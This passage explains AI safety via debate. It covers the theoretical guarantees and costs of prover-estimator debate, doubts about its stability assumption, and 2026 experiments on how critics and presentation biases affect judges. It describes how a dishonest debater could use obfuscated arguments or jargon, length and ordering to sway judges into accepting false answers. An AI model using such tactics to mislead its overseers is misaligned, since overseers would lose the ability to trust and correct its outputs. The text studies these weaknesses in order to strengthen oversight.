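- If a prover answers only a share *s* of the questions correctly, there is an estimator that holds its reward to at most *s*/ρ^(*d*+1) plus a small margin η. This estimator needs more computation than the prover, but only by a limited factor.

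With ρ = 2 and *d* = 3, the honest prover earns at least 0.0625 points. A prover that is right 60 percent of the time earns at most 0.0375 plus η. Training that rewards the prover should therefore favour correct answers if η is small and training finds a good enough estimator.

The second guarantee holds whether or not the argument is stable, so a prover can't win by making a false argument unstable. But a prover that has a true answer but only unstable arguments for it will also do badly. Judges who relied on the method would avoid accepting some false answers but would reject more true ones.

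The estimator's computation grows in proportion to *q* × 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims at each level. This factor is about 160,000 for five subclaims and almost 11 billion for ten, so the theorem is useful only if each level has few subclaims. The computation also grows with 1/η², and η must be much smaller than the rewards, which shrink as the debate gets deeper. With ρ = 4 and five levels, the honest prover's guaranteed reward is only 1/4,096. The proof gives upper limits on the computation, and a trained estimator might need much less.

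Small rewards also slow training. Developers need on the order of ρ^*d* debates (1,024 in this case) before they see a useful signal. If the opponent chose subclaims at random, it would need about *q*^*d* debates to catch one flaw. When every step in a chain is necessary, ρ = *q*, so prover-estimator debate has no advantage over random choice.

### Doubts about the stability assumption

An earlier preprint defined stability through conditional probabilities (the probability of one subclaim given the others), which made its main theorem wrong. The July 2026 revision instead uses the separate probability of each subclaim, as described above.

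It is also unclear how often stable arguments are available. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect them in empirical science and law, where many uncertain pieces of evidence support a conclusion, but they offer no measurements. They acknowledge that mathematical proofs can depend very precisely on individual claims, and suggest that debaters could write the mathematical parts of an argument in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, and use prover-estimator debate for the rest. Many real arguments mix the two kinds. For example, a report on a bridge might combine hundreds of measurements with one formula, and an error in the formula could make all the measurements irrelevant.

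Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't know whether a better method could work without stability. Their guarantees concern average rewards over many questions, so a judge could still reach the wrong verdict on a particular one. Their paper is theoretical and reports no experiments. They recommend that people training debaters give the two sides different roles, ask for explicit probabilities, and update the estimator several times for each update to the prover.

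### How judges use an opponent's objections

Experiments give some idea of how judges respond to a critic or an opposing debater. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker models judge a stronger model's answers to programming problems and visual logic puzzles. In one condition, the judge heard only from the model that had written the answer. In the other, a critic also said whether it agreed and why.

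The critic helped in three of five pairings of stronger and weaker models, reducing false acceptances by 7 to 10 percentage points with little effect on false rejections. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just repeating them. Neither was true in the other two. One judge, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 67 to 82 percent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one. The explanation is tentative because there were only five pairings.

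One objection from the critic produced the whole gain, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference. The useful objections were specific, such as an input for which a program gave the wrong output. An opponent facing an obfuscated argument can only say that there is a mistake somewhere, and a judge who checks a few steps will probably find them all correct. Elasky and colleagues did not test this case, and they note that the theory of obfuscated arguments doesn't directly apply to their setup.

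People may also give too much weight to how an argument sounds. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read one debate about a detective story and decide which of two suspects was guilty. In most of the debates, the researchers altered one side's arguments by adding jargon, length or faulty logic, or by changing the order to exploit first impressions. Overall, these changes moved verdicts towards the altered side by 8.6 percentage points (95 percent interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates were 11.1 points for length and 7.2 for jargon, but neither was statistically significant on its own. Only 30 percent of people correctly identified the altered side.

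The effect might be smaller in ordinary debates. Liu and colleagues kept only altered debates that had changed the verdict of at least one of six language models, which selected for persuasive alterations. They also left the other side's text unchanged, so the opponent could not object to the jargon or padding. The experiment shows that presentation can influence a judge who hears both sides, but it did not test whether an opponent who noticed the tactic could prevent that influence.

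Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied 507 people judging claims about scientific and technological developments outside their expertise. Among those who read a debate and judged alone, accuracy on the same question rose from 41.3 percent before reading to 57.6 percent after. Among those who heard from a single AI adviser, it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, which could easily be due to chance. The debate group started lower, so the difference between the groups after reading was only about 9 points. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though that fall was not statistically significant.

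So debate can help people judge claims they know little about, but more than 40 percent of the verdicts in that group were still wrong. The debaters also had only three turns of up to 100 words each, which left little room for a long argument with one hidden mistake.

A direct test of obfuscated arguments would need answers that the experimenter can show are wrong without finding the flaw in the argument, just as the Miller–Rabin test can show that a number is composite without finding a factor. A model that cannot locate the false step would argue for each wrong answer, and the experimenter would confirm that an equally capable critic cannot locate it either. Judges would then evaluate these arguments and honest ones of the same length under several time limits. Some judges would also see an estimator's probability for each step, so that the experimenter could measure whether the probabilities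 reduce false acceptances and how many honest arguments they lead judges to reject.
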